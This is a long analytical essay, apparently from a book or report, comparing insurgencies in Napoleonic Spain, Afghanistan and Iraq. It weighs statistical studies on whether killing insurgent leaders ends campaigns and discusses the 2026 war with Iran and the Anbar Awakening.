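Napoleon's army in Spain does not fit Lyall and Wilson's argument well. It had no motor vehicles, took much of its food from the countryside and met villagers every day, yet its generals still could not find the guerrillas. Farmers had good reason to lie to soldiers who came to seize their grain. Living among civilians helps an army find guerrillas only if some civilians want to talk and expect to survive doing so.

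French commanders often punished whole communities instead of individual fighters. On 2 May 1808 Murat announced that his troops would burn any village where someone killed a Frenchman. In May 1810 Marshal Soult declared that the only Spanish army was King Joseph's, and that the French would treat everyone else in arms as bandits and shoot them. In Navarre the French also arrested guerrillas' relatives. Mina, the guerrilla leader there, replied in December 1811 by declaring war without quarter on the French.

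The French threatened villages because they hoped the inhabitants would then restrain the guerrillas. But farmers could not stop a mounted band from attacking a convoy on a nearby road, and if they warned the garrison, the band might return to punish them. The French might burn their houses either way, so obedience gave them little protection. Fear of reprisals was not the only thing that decided whether people talked, however. Spaniards sometimes informed on bands that robbed them, which is how the French caught up with El Empecinado's men.

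The French came closest to solving the problem in Aragon, under Marshal Suchet. He executed captured guerrillas too, but he kept his troops better disciplined, raised taxes through Spanish officials and stationed garrisons across the province. In the autumn of 1811 he took much of his army to conquer Valencia. Within weeks El Empecinado and another guerrilla leader, José Durán, had captured the garrison at Calatayud, and Aragonese who had worked with the French there lost their protection.

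## Why removing leaders did not end the fighting

An occupier who cannot identify ordinary fighters may still be able to find their leaders, who are fewer and better known and have to send messages. Killing or capturing an opponent's leaders to make the organisation fail is called decapitation. It can disrupt command: orders and money stop arriving, planned attacks lapse, and the survivors have to agree on a successor while hiding from the forces that found the last one. This disruption helps the occupier, but often only for weeks or months. Decapitation can also remove the one person whose order to stop fighting the others would have obeyed, which may prolong the fighting by years.

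### A captive king and a captured guerrilla

Ferdinand's submission to Napoleon would have ended an ordinary dynastic war, but it did not end the fighting in Spain. Besides renouncing the crown, he signed a proclamation at Bordeaux on 12 May 1808, when he was already a captive, that released Spaniards from their duties to him and advised them to stay calm and trust the emperor. While held at Valençay, in central France, he sent Napoleon congratulations on French victories.

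The juntas fought in Ferdinand's name while Napoleon held him captive. They maintained that nothing he signed as a prisoner was binding, and they took whatever he did to please Napoleon as further proof that he was not free. On 1 January 1811 the Cortes, the parliament that had gathered near Cádiz, declared void any agreement the king made in captivity. Napoleon had wanted a king who would tell Spaniards to submit, but because he had imprisoned Ferdinand, those who wished to fight could ignore such an instruction and still call themselves loyal.

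French troops also caught guerrilla leaders, with little lasting benefit. In 1809 Javier Mina, a student of about twenty, led the best-known band in Navarre. The French captured him in March 1810 and sent him to the fortress of Vincennes, near Paris. His band broke up and rival chiefs competed for the men. His uncle, a farmer named Francisco Espoz, gathered a small part of the band, added the famous name Mina to his own and had one of his rivals shot. Within about two years he commanded several thousand men, far more than his nephew ever had. The capture disrupted command in Navarre, but it also allowed a more capable organiser to take over. The French could not have known this would happen, and another successor might have been less capable.

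### Saddam Hussein and Zarqawi

American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein near Tikrit on 13 December 2003. In the Brookings figures, attacks fell from 32 a day in November to 19 in December and January, then rose to 53 in April. American commanders said that papers found with him led them to cell leaders in Baghdad, so his capture may explain some of the winter lull. But the December average includes twelve days before the capture, and American troops had already stepped up their raids in November, so the figures do not show how much difference the capture made.

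The people who drove the violence up again in April 2004 had no loyalty to Saddam. Muqtada al-Sadr's followers had suffered under him, and many of the fighters in Fallujah were religious militants whom his government had persecuted. In April 2003 Saddam could perhaps have ordered officials and officers to hand over their offices and weapons, and some would have obeyed. He never did, and no Iraqi authority signed a surrender. By December 2003 most of the people shooting at Americans did not take his orders, so he could not have arranged a ceasefire even if he had wanted one.

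Abu Musab al-Zarqawi was leading an active organisation, al-Qaeda in Iraq, when American aircraft killed him on 7 June 2006. Attacks rose from an average of 75 a day in January to 100 in June and about 180 in October. This makes it unlikely that his death calmed the country, but it does not prove that killing him made things worse. The counts cover every armed group, and violence had been climbing since the bombing of the Samarra mosque in February.

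In Tankel's *No Silver Bullets*, a set of reviews of a book on removing leaders, Craig Whiteside, a former American army officer who studies the Islamic State, argues that Zarqawi's killing helped his group. Zarqawi was a controversial foreigner, while Abu Umar al-Baghdadi, who became the group's political leader, was a little-known Iraqi bureaucrat. That autumn the group declared itself the Islamic State of Iraq and set requirements for its leader, including religious training and descent from the Prophet Muhammad's tribe. This attached authority to the post instead of the man. When American forces killed a later leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in 2019, the group announced a successor without revealing his real name, and none of its foreign branches broke away.

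The sequence fits Whiteside's argument, but some of these changes might have come without the air strike, because Zarqawi had already placed his group under a council with an Iraqi figurehead in January 2006. Good succession rules also did not protect the group when many of Anbar's tribes turned on it in the year after the strike, which did it much more harm than the loss of its founder.

### How firm were the Taliban's offers?

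Mullah Omar escaped and stayed hidden until he died in 2013. *Unbeatable* reports that he fled to Pakistan, but the Dutch journalist Bette Dam later concluded from interviews, including with his bodyguard, that he spent his remaining years in the Afghan province of Zabul. Senior Taliban concealed his death until 2015 while their men went on fighting in his name. Most fighters did not know he had died, so the insurgency did not depend on him for daily command. In late 2001, though, he was probably the only man who could have told nearly all the Taliban to stop fighting and expected them to listen.

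In 2001 and 2002 the Americans and Karzai turned down Taliban overtures that may have amounted to a surrender. The best-documented one came in the first week of December 2001, when a Taliban delegation that included the defence minister, Mullah Obaidullah, met Karzai north of Kandahar. The journalist Anand Gopal reported in *The Battle for Afghanistan* (2010) that the Taliban mainly wanted immunity from arrest and would stay out of politics in return. They also agreed to give up Kandahar, their last city. Karzai seemed open to an amnesty, but Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, publicly rejected any deal that would leave Mullah Omar free.

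There is some evidence that the delegation was sincere. The Taliban abandoned Kandahar within days, and many went home. In January 2002 Obaidullah and several other former ministers surrendered to Gul Agha Sherzai, the new governor, who released them over American objections. Obaidullah later helped lead the insurgency. The former foreign minister, Wakil Ahmad Muttawakil, surrendered in February and went to an American prison.

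Other evidence suggests the opposite. Nobody has published a text with Mullah Omar's signature, and witnesses differ on whether he approved the terms. He disappeared instead of giving himself up. As far as is known, the delegation did not offer to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, which Washington wanted most. Men under heavy bombing also had strong reason to promise whatever would let them leave the city alive. The approaches in 2002 came from various figures, many by then in Pakistan, and it is even less clear whom they represented.

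On balance, the offer of December 2001 was serious enough to test, but saying that the United States refused the Taliban's surrender overstates what happened. Testing the offer would have taken fairly little effort. Karzai could have promised safety to named men who stayed at home, and the Americans could have watched who kept the bargain. This would not have removed the warlord governors or closed the Pakistani border, and commanders such as Jalaluddin Haqqani might have fought on regardless. But it would have given some of the people who rebuilt the Taliban a reason not to, while the movement still had a leader whose agreement could bind them.

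### Orders to stop fighting

Japan in 1945 shows how such a leader can end the fighting. On 15 August Emperor Hirohito announced on the radio that his government had accepted the Allied terms. More than three million Japanese soldiers were still overseas, many in places the Allies had not retaken. The night before, a group of officers had occupied the palace and searched for the recording of his speech, but senior commanders refused to support them. Hirohito then sent princes to the armies in China, Manchuria and South-East Asia to confirm that the order was genuine. Almost everyone obeyed. One exception was Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda, who did not believe the news and hid in the Philippine jungle until his former commander flew in to relieve him of duty in 1974.

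Some Americans had wanted to try Hirohito as a war criminal, but the Allies kept him as emperor, partly because he could get the Japanese to obey the surrender. Other conditions might each have also prevented an insurgency in Japan. Bombing had burned its cities, food was short, and guerrillas on an island had no friendly border to cross. The Japanese government and police also kept working, under orders from a very large occupying force. But the emperor's authority best explains why undefeated armies far from Japan laid down their weapons within weeks.

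Germany complicates the comparison because its leader was dead. In *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026), Anand Toprani and Dillon Prochnicki point out that resistance collapsed almost immediately after Hitler's suicide in April 1945. Hitler had been the main obstacle to surrender, and his successor, Admiral Dönitz, wanted only to end the war. Removing a leader can therefore bring peace closer if he is the one preventing it and the army will obey his successor. But Soviet troops were already in Berlin, so the German case cannot show what Hitler's death would have done by itself.

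A captured leader can sometimes persuade his followers to stop fighting too. Turkey seized Abdullah Öcalan, head of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), in 1999. From prison he told his fighters to stop and leave Turkey, and most did. The war resumed in 2004. In 2025, after 26 years in custody, he called on the PKK to dissolve itself, and its leaders announced that they would. Öcalan's followers still accepted his instructions as his own, whereas the Spanish insurgents disregarded Ferdinand's because he was a captive. The responses differed because the Spanish insurgents wanted to fight and had a rival government to authorise it.

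### Three studies that disagree

The political scientist Jenna Jordan collected 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which governments targeted the leaders of terrorist groups. She reports in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin’s Death?* that 53 per cent of the groups that lost leaders fell apart, compared with 70 per cent of those that never lost one. Old, large and religious groups were the hardest to break up. She attributes this to bureaucracy, which makes succession easier, and to local support, which keeps recruits and money coming whoever is in charge. Israel killed two top leaders of Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, in 2004, and Hamas won the Palestinian elections two years later.

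That comparison is biased against decapitation. If a group collapses in its first year, the government has little time to catch its leader, so short-lived groups are overrepresented among those that never lost one. Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, addresses this with a survival model, which estimates a group's risk of ending in each year, given that it has lasted until then. He followed 207 groups from 1970 to 2008. Those that lost a top leader were between 3.6 and 6.7 times more likely to end, depending on how long he assumed the effect lasted.

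Price also found that the effect weakens with time. In his fuller model, losing the leader multiplies the risk of ending by e^(2.17 − 0.073t), where t is measured in years. The multiplier is about 8.8 at the start, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty, by which point he thinks there may be no real effect. If so, a state that takes decades to catch a leader gains little from doing so.

Governments may also target insurgent leaders when already winning, which would make removing them look useful even if it had no effect. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* therefore compares attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed, since luck often decides the outcome. In 1916, for example, an American team poisoned the morning coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and was only mildly ill. If chance determines which attempts succeed, later differences between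 the two sets of campaigns should come from the loss of the leader. Johnston checked for other differences and found only one that came close to statistical significance, the size of the country's population.

He found 118 attempts to remove insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns, and 46 of the attempts succeeded. In years when an attempt succeeded, the campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end than in years when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. About 9 per cent of campaigns in his sample ended in any given year. Adding 27 points gives 36 per cent, so nearly two campaigns in three would still continue. Insurgent attacks fell by half to four-fifths in his models that adjust for the region and the method of attack, but he found no clear change without those adjustments.

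| | Jordan | Price | Johnston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 298 incidents, 1945–2004 | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns, 1975–2003 |
| Leaders counted | Top and senior | Top only | Top only |
| Compared with | Groups that never lost a leader | Groups that had not lost a leader | Attempts that failed |
| Measure of success | Collapse of the group | End of the group, however long it takes | End of the campaign or government victory that year, and levels of violence |
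| Result | 53% collapsed, against 70% of the others | 3.6 to 6.7 times more likely to end | 27 points more likely to end, 32 points more likely to be a government win |

The studies disagree partly because they cover different kinds of groups and leaders. In *Article Review 15* (2012), a review of Johnston's and Price's studies, Jordan notes that Johnston studied insurgencies, which need not target civilians, while she and Price studied terrorist groups. She also thinks that looking only at top leaders may bias results towards success. Her later book, *Leadership Decapitation*, supports this, finding that removing the top leader is more likely to end a group's activity than removing someone just below him. Studies that include deputies will therefore tend to report a weaker effect.

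Jordan and Price also disagree about how long to wait before judging the effect of losing a leader. Jordan originally tested whether a group collapsed within two years. Price considers this too strict, and compares it to judging chemotherapy by its short-term side effects. Jordan replies that only about 30 per cent of the groups in Price's data that lost a leader ended within two years, and that if a group ends ten years later, the cause may be something else. Both objections are reasonable, but the time limit cannot explain the whole difference between their findings, because Price still found a higher risk of a group ending when he limited the effect to one or two years after the loss.

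Differences in statistical method cannot explain why Price's and Jordan's simple tallies point in opposite directions. In Price's figures, about 71 per cent of the groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008, against 58 per cent of the rest. Jordan's percentages are nearly the reverse. Apart from a few groups on official terrorism lists, Price included only those that had carried out at least four attacks and killed someone. This excluded many tiny groups that vanished before anyone hunted their leaders. The choice of cases therefore matters at least as much as the statistical method.

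The data on violence are also flawed. Jordan attributes five attacks in 2006 to al-Qaeda in Iraq, using a figure from a widely used database of terrorist incidents. Whiteside has collected 1,104 statements that the group issued that year, over 90 per cent of which claimed one or more attacks. Insurgents exaggerate, but not enough to explain this difference. Any estimate of the effect of Zarqawi's death based on the database would therefore mostly reflect the attacks missing from it.

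Price's and Johnston's studies have the stronger designs, and losing a top leader probably does shorten a campaign on average. But the average is a poor guide to Spain, Afghanistan or Iraq. In Iraq dozens of groups fought at once, and killing one group's leader could not stop the others from fighting. The Taliban had a council, a deputy and commissions, the kind of bureaucracy that Jordan expects to survive the loss of a leader. Megan Stewart, another contributor to the reviews Tankel introduces, observes that the traits Jordan associates with resilience also distinguish an insurgent movement from a small terrorist band. None of these studies records whether the lost leader could have ordered a surrender, so they cannot show what an occupier gives up by killing him.

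### Groups that merge and break up

Another line of research tries to explain insurgent violence without reference to leaders. For *Common Ecology Quantifies Human Insurgency*, published in *Nature* in 2009, Juan Camilo Bohorquez and colleagues gathered data on 54,679 violent events from nine conflicts, including Iraq, Afghanistan, Colombia and Peru, and counted how many attacks killed one person, two people and so on. In each conflict, the counts roughly followed a power law, with the number of attacks that killed x people proportional to x^(−α) and α close to 2.5. At that value, an attack that kills 20 people is about 5.7 times rarer than one that kills 10, and an attack that kills 100 is about 316 times rarer than one that kills 10.

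To explain the exponent, Bohorquez and colleagues modelled a fixed number of fighters divided into groups. At each step the model chooses a group at random, with larger groups more likely to be chosen. With a small probability v, the group scatters into single fighters, as it might if it sensed danger. Otherwise it merges with another group chosen in the same way. After many steps, the fighters settle into a steady mix of many small groups and a few big ones.

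The mix follows from a balance. Let x(s) be the share of all fighters who belong to groups of size s. Groups of that size appear when two smaller ones merge, and disappear when they scatter or merge with others. In the steady state these cancel out, so for every size above one:

x(s) = [(1 − v) / (2 − v)] × [x(1)x(s − 1) + x(2)x(s − 2) + … + x(s − 1)x(1)]

When v is small, x(s), the share of fighters in groups of size s, falls in proportion to s^(−1.5), except at very large sizes. Dividing this share by the group size gives the number of groups, which falls in proportion to s^(−2.5). If every group is equally likely to attack, and deaths are proportional to the number of attackers, then the distribution of deaths per attack also has an exponent of 2.5. If larger groups attacked more often, in proportion to their size, the exponent would be 1.5.

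In an insurgency like this, killing a commander matters little, because his group would soon have merged or scattered anyway and his men join others. That sounds like the fragmented Sunni insurgency in Iraq. But the model contains no leaders, so it cannot show that they are unimportant. Attacks in Peru, one of its nine conflicts, fitted the power law even though the Shining Path, a Maoist movement, depended heavily on Abimael Guzmán. As Johnston notes, his capture in 1992 crippled the movement's bid for power.

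Other processes can produce a similar pattern. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found an exponent of about 2.4 for terrorist attacks worldwide and offered another explanation. Attackers who plan for longer can kill more people, but the police have more time to catch them. If potential deaths grow exponentially with planning time while the chance of escaping detection shrinks exponentially, deaths from successful attacks follow a power law, even if groups never merge or scatter. A mathematical model in which groups link up at random and never break apart also gives an exponent of exactly 2.5 at the moment when one giant group is about to form.

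A match with the exponent is therefore weak evidence for any particular account of how insurgents organise. Watching real groups merge and split would give better evidence, but the casualty counts do not record this. The counts are also least reliable for small attacks, since journalists often miss a single death in a remote village.

The model also omits a risk of merging. Cells have to contact each other before they can join forces, and security services find them through that contact. Johnston therefore argues that pushing an organisation into isolated cells may weaken it, because the cells struggle to mount large or complex attacks. Jordan answers that groups which were already decentralised when they lost their leader cope better than those forced to decentralise afterwards. Many Iraqi groups were of the first kind, since they had never had a central command.

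### Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, with the overthrow of the Islamic Republic as one of their stated aims. An air strike on the first day killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Jackson (2026) argues in *An Unlearned Lesson* that American and Israeli leaders had treated decapitation as a "magic bullet" that would bring either a more moderate government or a collapse.

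Neither happened. Iran named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as supreme leader about a week later. Vatanka (2026), in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran’s regime*, thought the succession mattered less than the growing power of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects the regime. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, the Guards adopted a doctrine of dispersed defence in 2005, after watching Saddam's centralised command collapse, and in 2008 reorganised into 31 provincial commands. Each has its own intelligence and supplies, and may act without waiting for Tehran.

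Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's new supreme leader, stayed out of sight. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, reported in July that he had not sent even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. That month Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures making the decisions. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) judged that the state had nevertheless kept its cohesion and its security forces, and it could still fire missiles across the region. According to Oghbai (2026), in *Why Tehran Is Suddenly Building Mojtaba Khamenei’s Religious Credentials*, Mojtaba was still supreme leader on 2 December, and the clergy were still trying to build up his religious standing. Oghbai writes for an exiled opposition group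 that wants the regime gone, so he has no reason to overstate its survival.

Iran shows that a state with prepared institutions can replace its leader during a war. The United States and Israel did not launch a full ground invasion, and Iran's army was never conventionally defeated. Officials kept collecting salaries and policing the streets, and Khamenei's successors inherited a working government. The Taliban had no government in 2002 and had to find one another again. Because Iran's institutions survived, its case is not evidence about insurgency, and we cannot tell from it whether Iranians would have fought on if they had lost those institutions as well as their leader.

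The killing may still have made the war harder to end. Bucy, a former CIA analyst, argues in *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* (2026) that the strikes moved power to military hardliners who favour more aggressive tactics and no longer have the elder Khamenei's caution to restrain them. He thinks the survivors regard themselves as "dead men walking", so threats can hardly deter them. He acknowledges that he is interpreting a secretive leadership from the outside. But the two sides had still not reached a settlement when he wrote in late October, nearly eight months after a war that the White House had expected to last a few weeks.

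## How the three wars ended

France lost Spain and the Taliban recovered Afghanistan, while the political system that the Americans set up in Iraq has survived.

| | Spain | Afghanistan | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of the capital | December 1808 | November 2001 | April 2003 |
| Time from then to serious insurgency | None, since resistance had already begun | 5 to 31 months, depending on the definition | About 1 month |
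| Total duration | About 6 years, 1808–1814 | Nearly 20 years, 2001–2021 | Nearly 9 years, 2003–2011, then a second war from 2014 to 2017 |
| Peak occupying force | About 355,000 | About 140,000 | About 185,000 |
| Deaths | Roughly 215,000 to 500,000 Spaniards and perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 French troops | About 176,000 killed directly | About 160,000 recorded violent deaths by 2011; some surveys imply over 400,000 |
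| Outcome | French expelled, old king restored | Taliban back in power | Elected government survived, Islamic State lost its territory |

The death tolls are not strictly comparable. The Spanish figures include deaths from famine and disease, which killed more people than battle did. The Afghan figure leaves out such deaths, and the lower Iraqi figure counts only killings recorded by the press, hospitals or morgues. A 2019 Brown University estimate, quoted in Ripon Forum, put deaths in all the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks at 770,000 to 801,000, including at least 312,000 civilians.

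It is also hard to say when an insurgency has ended. Attacks may fall while the organisation behind them waits, and even if the organisation breaks up, the people, weapons and grievances that produced it may remain. The insurgency's return becomes unlikely only when these change too. Commanders usually report the fall in attacks because it is the easiest of these changes to measure.

### Aragon and the end of French rule

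Suchet took command of the French corps in Aragon in May 1809, three months after the siege of Zaragoza ruined the regional capital. He lost his first battle, at Alcañiz, but in June he beat the Spanish regulars at María and Belchite and drove them out of Aragon. He then had no enemy army near his province, which was true of few other French generals in Spain.

In 1810 Napoleon made Suchet governor of Aragon and told him to support his troops from local revenue. Suchet consulted landowners and clergy, kept Spanish officials in their posts and replaced seizures with regular taxes. The taxes were heavy, but his soldiers were paid on time, so they had less reason to loot, and they spent much of the money in local markets. For about two years most of Aragon was quiet enough for him to take much of his army away to capture Lérida, Tortosa and Tarragona.

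Suchet's departure for Valencia in the autumn of 1811 showed how much the peace in Aragon depended on troops. He had reduced the violence, but guerrilla bands had survived on the edges of the province. The French lost Calatayud, and Espoz y Mina came over from Navarre and destroyed an Italian column in French service near Ayerbe. Napoleon sent other divisions to restore order and told Marmont to detach men from the Portuguese border to help take Valencia. The city surrendered on 9 January 1812. Ten days later Wellington stormed the border fortress of Ciudad Rodrigo, which Marmont was now too weak to save.

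Napoleon was also withdrawing troops for Russia, and French rule began to shrink. Wellington took Badajoz in April, won at Salamanca in July and entered Madrid in August. Marshal Soult had to abandon the siege of Cádiz and all of Andalusia to avoid being cut off. Wellington then failed to take Burgos and retreated to Portugal, and the French briefly retook Madrid, but they never recovered the south.

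After the disaster in Russia, Napoleon recalled thousands more veterans. He also ordered his generals to clear the guerrillas from northern Spain, so when Wellington advanced in the summer of 1813, several French divisions were away hunting them. On 21 June, at Vitoria, about 80,000 allied troops beat some 60,000 under Joseph and captured nearly all their guns. Suchet had not lost a major battle in the east, but he had to give up Valencia, and the French left Zaragoza within weeks.

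De la Pisa argues that the French lost because Napoleon insisted on treating the war in Spain as a conventional one and told his generals to seek a decisive battle. Suchet's success in Aragon partly supports this, because he governed as well as fought. But good government there could not have stopped Wellington at Vitoria. De la Pisa also considers Spain the leading cause of Napoleon's fall, and quotes Napoleon's remark in exile that the war was "a real ulcer". Although the war certainly drained the French army for six years, Napoleon lost a larger army within six months in Russia.

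Napoleon recognised Ferdinand as king in December 1813 and released him the following March. Ferdinand abolished the constitution that the Cortes had written in his absence. In September 1814 Espoz y Mina, who had fought in Ferdinand's name, tried to seize Pamplona from the king, failed and fled to France.

### The tribes of Anbar change sides

In Iraq, the occupier's position improved suddenly in 2007. Between May and December, monthly American deaths fell from 126 to 23, and monthly civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 to about 500. From mid-2008 to mid-2011, about 200 civilians died each month, roughly a tenth of the rate in late 2006.

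Two changes came shortly before this decline. Sunni tribes in Anbar turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq in the autumn of 2006, a movement called the Anbar Awakening. In January 2007 President Bush announced the "surge", which sent about 30,000 more American troops for roughly a year under a new commander, David Petraeus. Petraeus moved soldiers out of large bases into small posts among the population and gave them the job of protecting Iraqi civilians. Before that, the main aim had been to hand the fighting over to Iraqi forces.

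The tribes had tried to change sides before. Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, in *Testing the Surge*, describe four attempts between 2004 and early 2006, all of which failed:

- The Albu Nimr, a large tribe, offered men for local defence in 2004. The Americans assigned a dozen special forces soldiers to work with them, and the alliance collapsed when al-Qaeda struck back.
- In 2005 the Albu Mahal formed the Hamza Brigade near the Syrian border. It asked for American help, got little, and by September al-Qaeda had driven it out of its home town.
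- The Desert Protectors supplied perhaps 1,000 recruits from late 2005. About a third resigned when the coalition told them to serve away from home.
- Seventeen elders, most from one tribe, founded the Anbar People's Council in November 2005. Al-Qaeda bombed a recruiting drive, killing 70 people, and murdered almost half of the founders. The council broke up within about two months.

Sheikh Sattar of the Albu Risha, a smaller tribe than the Albu Nimr, succeeded where these groups had failed. His men worked with the American brigade in Ramadi, whose new outposts could protect them. As such alliances spread in 2007, the Americans paid local fighters $300 a month each as "Sons of Iraq", and by the end of the year there were about 100,000 of them. Many had been insurgents and knew the names, safe houses and bomb factories of their former allies, which American troops had spent four years trying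 to learn. Al-Qaeda killed Sattar with a bomb in 2007, but this time the movement survived.

### Troops, tribes or both?

Analysts have offered four explanations for the fall in violence. Some credit the new troops and tactics alone, some credit the tribes' change of side alone, and some argue that neither would have worked without the other. Others argue that the sectarian killing died down because Sunni and Shia no longer lived in the same neighbourhoods.

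To choose between them, Biddle and colleagues used 193,264 military reports of violent incidents and interviewed 70 coalition officers. They reject the burn-out theory. Anbar was almost entirely Sunni, so it had no mixed neighbourhoods to separate, yet it was among the most violent provinces. In Baghdad, after Muqtada al-Sadr's militia drove Sunnis out of mixed districts, it used those districts as bases to attack Sunni ones. By mid-2007 it had taken perhaps half of the Sunni centre, and many targets remained when the killing declined.

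The surge was also too small to explain much by itself. When it began, about 155,000 foreign troops and 323,000 Iraqi soldiers and police were already in the country. Adding 30,000 Americans and 37,000 Iraqis raised the total by 14 per cent, and the additional Americans were due to leave within about a year.

To separate the effects of troops and tribes, Biddle and colleagues looked at 38 areas where the Sons of Iraq formed. They expressed each month's incidents as a percentage of that area's worst month, then fitted one straight line to the three months before the group formed and another to the three months after. Violence should already have been falling fast before the tribes joined if the surge was enough, but the fall should have sped up afterwards if the surge needed them. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

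| Areas | Number | Where the trend improved afterwards | Average monthly change before | Average monthly change after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38 | 24 | −2.5 points | −5.8 points |
| Violence rising beforehand | 19 | 19 | +7.1 points | −9.8 points |
| Violence not rising beforehand | 19 | 5 | about −12 points | about −2 points |

Biddle and colleagues conclude that the surge and the Awakening worked together. If violence had kept falling at its earlier rate, it would have been no lower when the surge ended in July 2008 than in mid-2006. Of fourteen exceptions, they find only three that clearly support the view that the surge alone reduced violence, and they treat the rest as ambiguous. In parts of Diyala province, for example, violence fell steeply without the Sons of Iraq, but only because commanders sent in 25,000 American and 50,000 Iraqi troops, a density they could not have matched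 across the country.

The statistical test is weaker than the count of 24 areas out of 38 suggests. Almost all the support comes from places where violence was still rising. If violence simply rose, peaked and faded, it would produce much the same pattern, with rising areas turning down and falling areas levelling off, even if the Sons of Iraq had no effect. Biddle and colleagues checked other time intervals and found that the average fall still sped up, but they had no comparable areas without Sons of Iraq. The four failed realignments are better evidence, because in those cases similar tribes made a similar choice without enough protection.

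*Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, by Minkov and Tikuisis, finds that violence had generally peaked before the surge and attributes the decline to several earlier trends. National counts support this only in part, since attacks averaged about 180 a day in both October 2006 and June 2007. A 2012 post on the blog Musings on Iraq, *Critique of “Testing The Surge,” Article Misses Major Factors That Reduced Violence*, argues that Biddle and colleagues misread the fighting in Baghdad as an unrelenting battle for territory. Their account relies entirely on coalition officers, so the burn-out theory may explain more of the decline in Baghdad than they allow.

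In their account, the Awakening also helped to quieten the Shia militias. Many Shia had put up with Sadr's men as protection against Sunni attacks. As that threat faded, they resented his militia's crimes more, and American brigades were free to fight the militia. Sadr declared a ceasefire in August 2007.

### From remnant to Islamic State

The tribes had made their bargain with American officers rather than with Iraq's Shia-led government. Many leaders of the Sons of Iraq wanted the Americans to keep Iraqi forces out of their areas. The prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, distrusted these armed Sunnis. His government took over paying them in 2008 and 2009, but gave permanent jobs to only some of them. American troops left in December 2011. Within days the authorities issued an arrest warrant for the Sunni vice-president, and by the end of 2012 large protests had begun in Sunni cities.

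Al-Qaeda in Iraq, which now called itself the Islamic State of Iraq, had lost most of its territory and many of its men. But it kept a core of experienced members around Mosul, where it extorted money from businesses, and it murdered tribal leaders who had joined the Awakening. The Syrian civil war, which began in 2011, gave it recruits, weapons and territory across the border. In July 2013 it attacked the prison at Abu Ghraib and freed several hundred inmates, many of them veteran fighters.

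In January 2014 the Islamic State of Iraq and Syria (ISIS) and its allies took Fallujah. In June perhaps 1,500 ISIS fighters took Mosul from a garrison many times larger on paper, as soldiers took off their uniforms and fled. The Americans had spent years building this army to replace the one they dissolved in 2003. ISIS declared a caliphate, renamed itself Islamic State and soon held about a third of Iraq. The surge and the Awakening had reduced the violence for five years without destroying the organisation or settling the Sunnis' place in the state.

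The second war did more damage to the organisation, because it now had cities to defend and fought for them in the open. Iraqi soldiers, Kurdish forces and Iranian-backed militias retook its territory with help from a US-led coalition, and the battle for Mosul alone lasted nine months. Hürriyet Daily News' *US-led coalition ends mission in Iraq* (2026) dates the group's defeat to 2017 in Iraq and 2019 in Syria. Coalition troops stayed to fight the remnants.

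The last American troops left Iraq on 30 September 2026, from an air base at Irbil in the Kurdish north. According to Associated Press' *The US military says its withdrawal of troops from Iraq is complete* (2026), only scattered sleeper cells of the Islamic State remained. A Pentagon spokesman said the campaign had defeated the group "as an organized military threat", though many Kurds still fear its return.

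Iraq's government also lacks full control of the country's weapons. It first linked the American departure to disarming the militias, but the powerful groups close to Iran refused or set conditions it was unlikely to meet. The prime minister, Ali al-Zaidi, has moved the deadline to June 2027.

### Afghanistan's surge and collapse

President Barack Obama tried something similar in Afghanistan. In December 2009 he ordered 30,000 more troops there and said they would begin to leave in July 2011. The troops pushed the Taliban out of much of central Helmand and the districts around Kandahar. But no large part of the Taliban changed sides, whereas many Iraqi insurgents had. The Americans armed villagers as local police instead, and Biddle and colleagues warned in 2012 that these were no substitute for the Sons of Iraq, who had changed sides in organised groups and had inside knowledge of the enemy.

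Counterterrorism special forces under General Stanley McChrystal meanwhile went from several raids and strikes a week to ten or more a night, according to Schroden's *What Have We Learned from the 9/11 Wars?* (2026). They used papers and telephones from one raid to find targets for the next, and commanders assumed that speeding up this cycle would eventually cripple the enemy.

This approach badly weakened al-Qaeda, which in Afghanistan was small, hierarchical and mostly Arab. The Taliban were 30 to 50 times larger, decentralised and entirely Afghan. American forces killed thousands of their commanders and perhaps 10,000 or more of their fighters, yet the movement grew almost continuously. Schroden blames this partly on a method that came from plans for destroying physical systems such as electrical grids, which cannot recruit replacements as the Taliban could.

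Schroden adds that the planners studied only the enemy and ignored the effect on everyone else. Published estimates of how often a raid or strike got its intended target range from 50 to 95 per cent. At ten raids or strikes a night, that would mean between about 180 and 1,800 misses a year. Schroden treats these as mistaken attacks on civilians, but some must have been at the right house on a night when the target was away. He concludes that the raids were counterproductive. The Taliban's growth shows that killing on this scale was not enough to stop them, but it doesn't prove his conclusion, because they also had Pakistan's help and a corrupt government to fight.

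Most foreign combat troops left by the end of 2014, and Afghan forces then lost thousands of men a year. The United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha on 29 February 2020 that left out the Afghan government. The Americans promised to withdraw all foreign forces within 14 months. In return, the Taliban promised to prevent al-Qaeda and others from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States, and to begin talks with other Afghans. The agreement also provided for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners. The Taliban largely stopped attacking Americans but kept fighting the Afghan army, and the talks produced no settlement.

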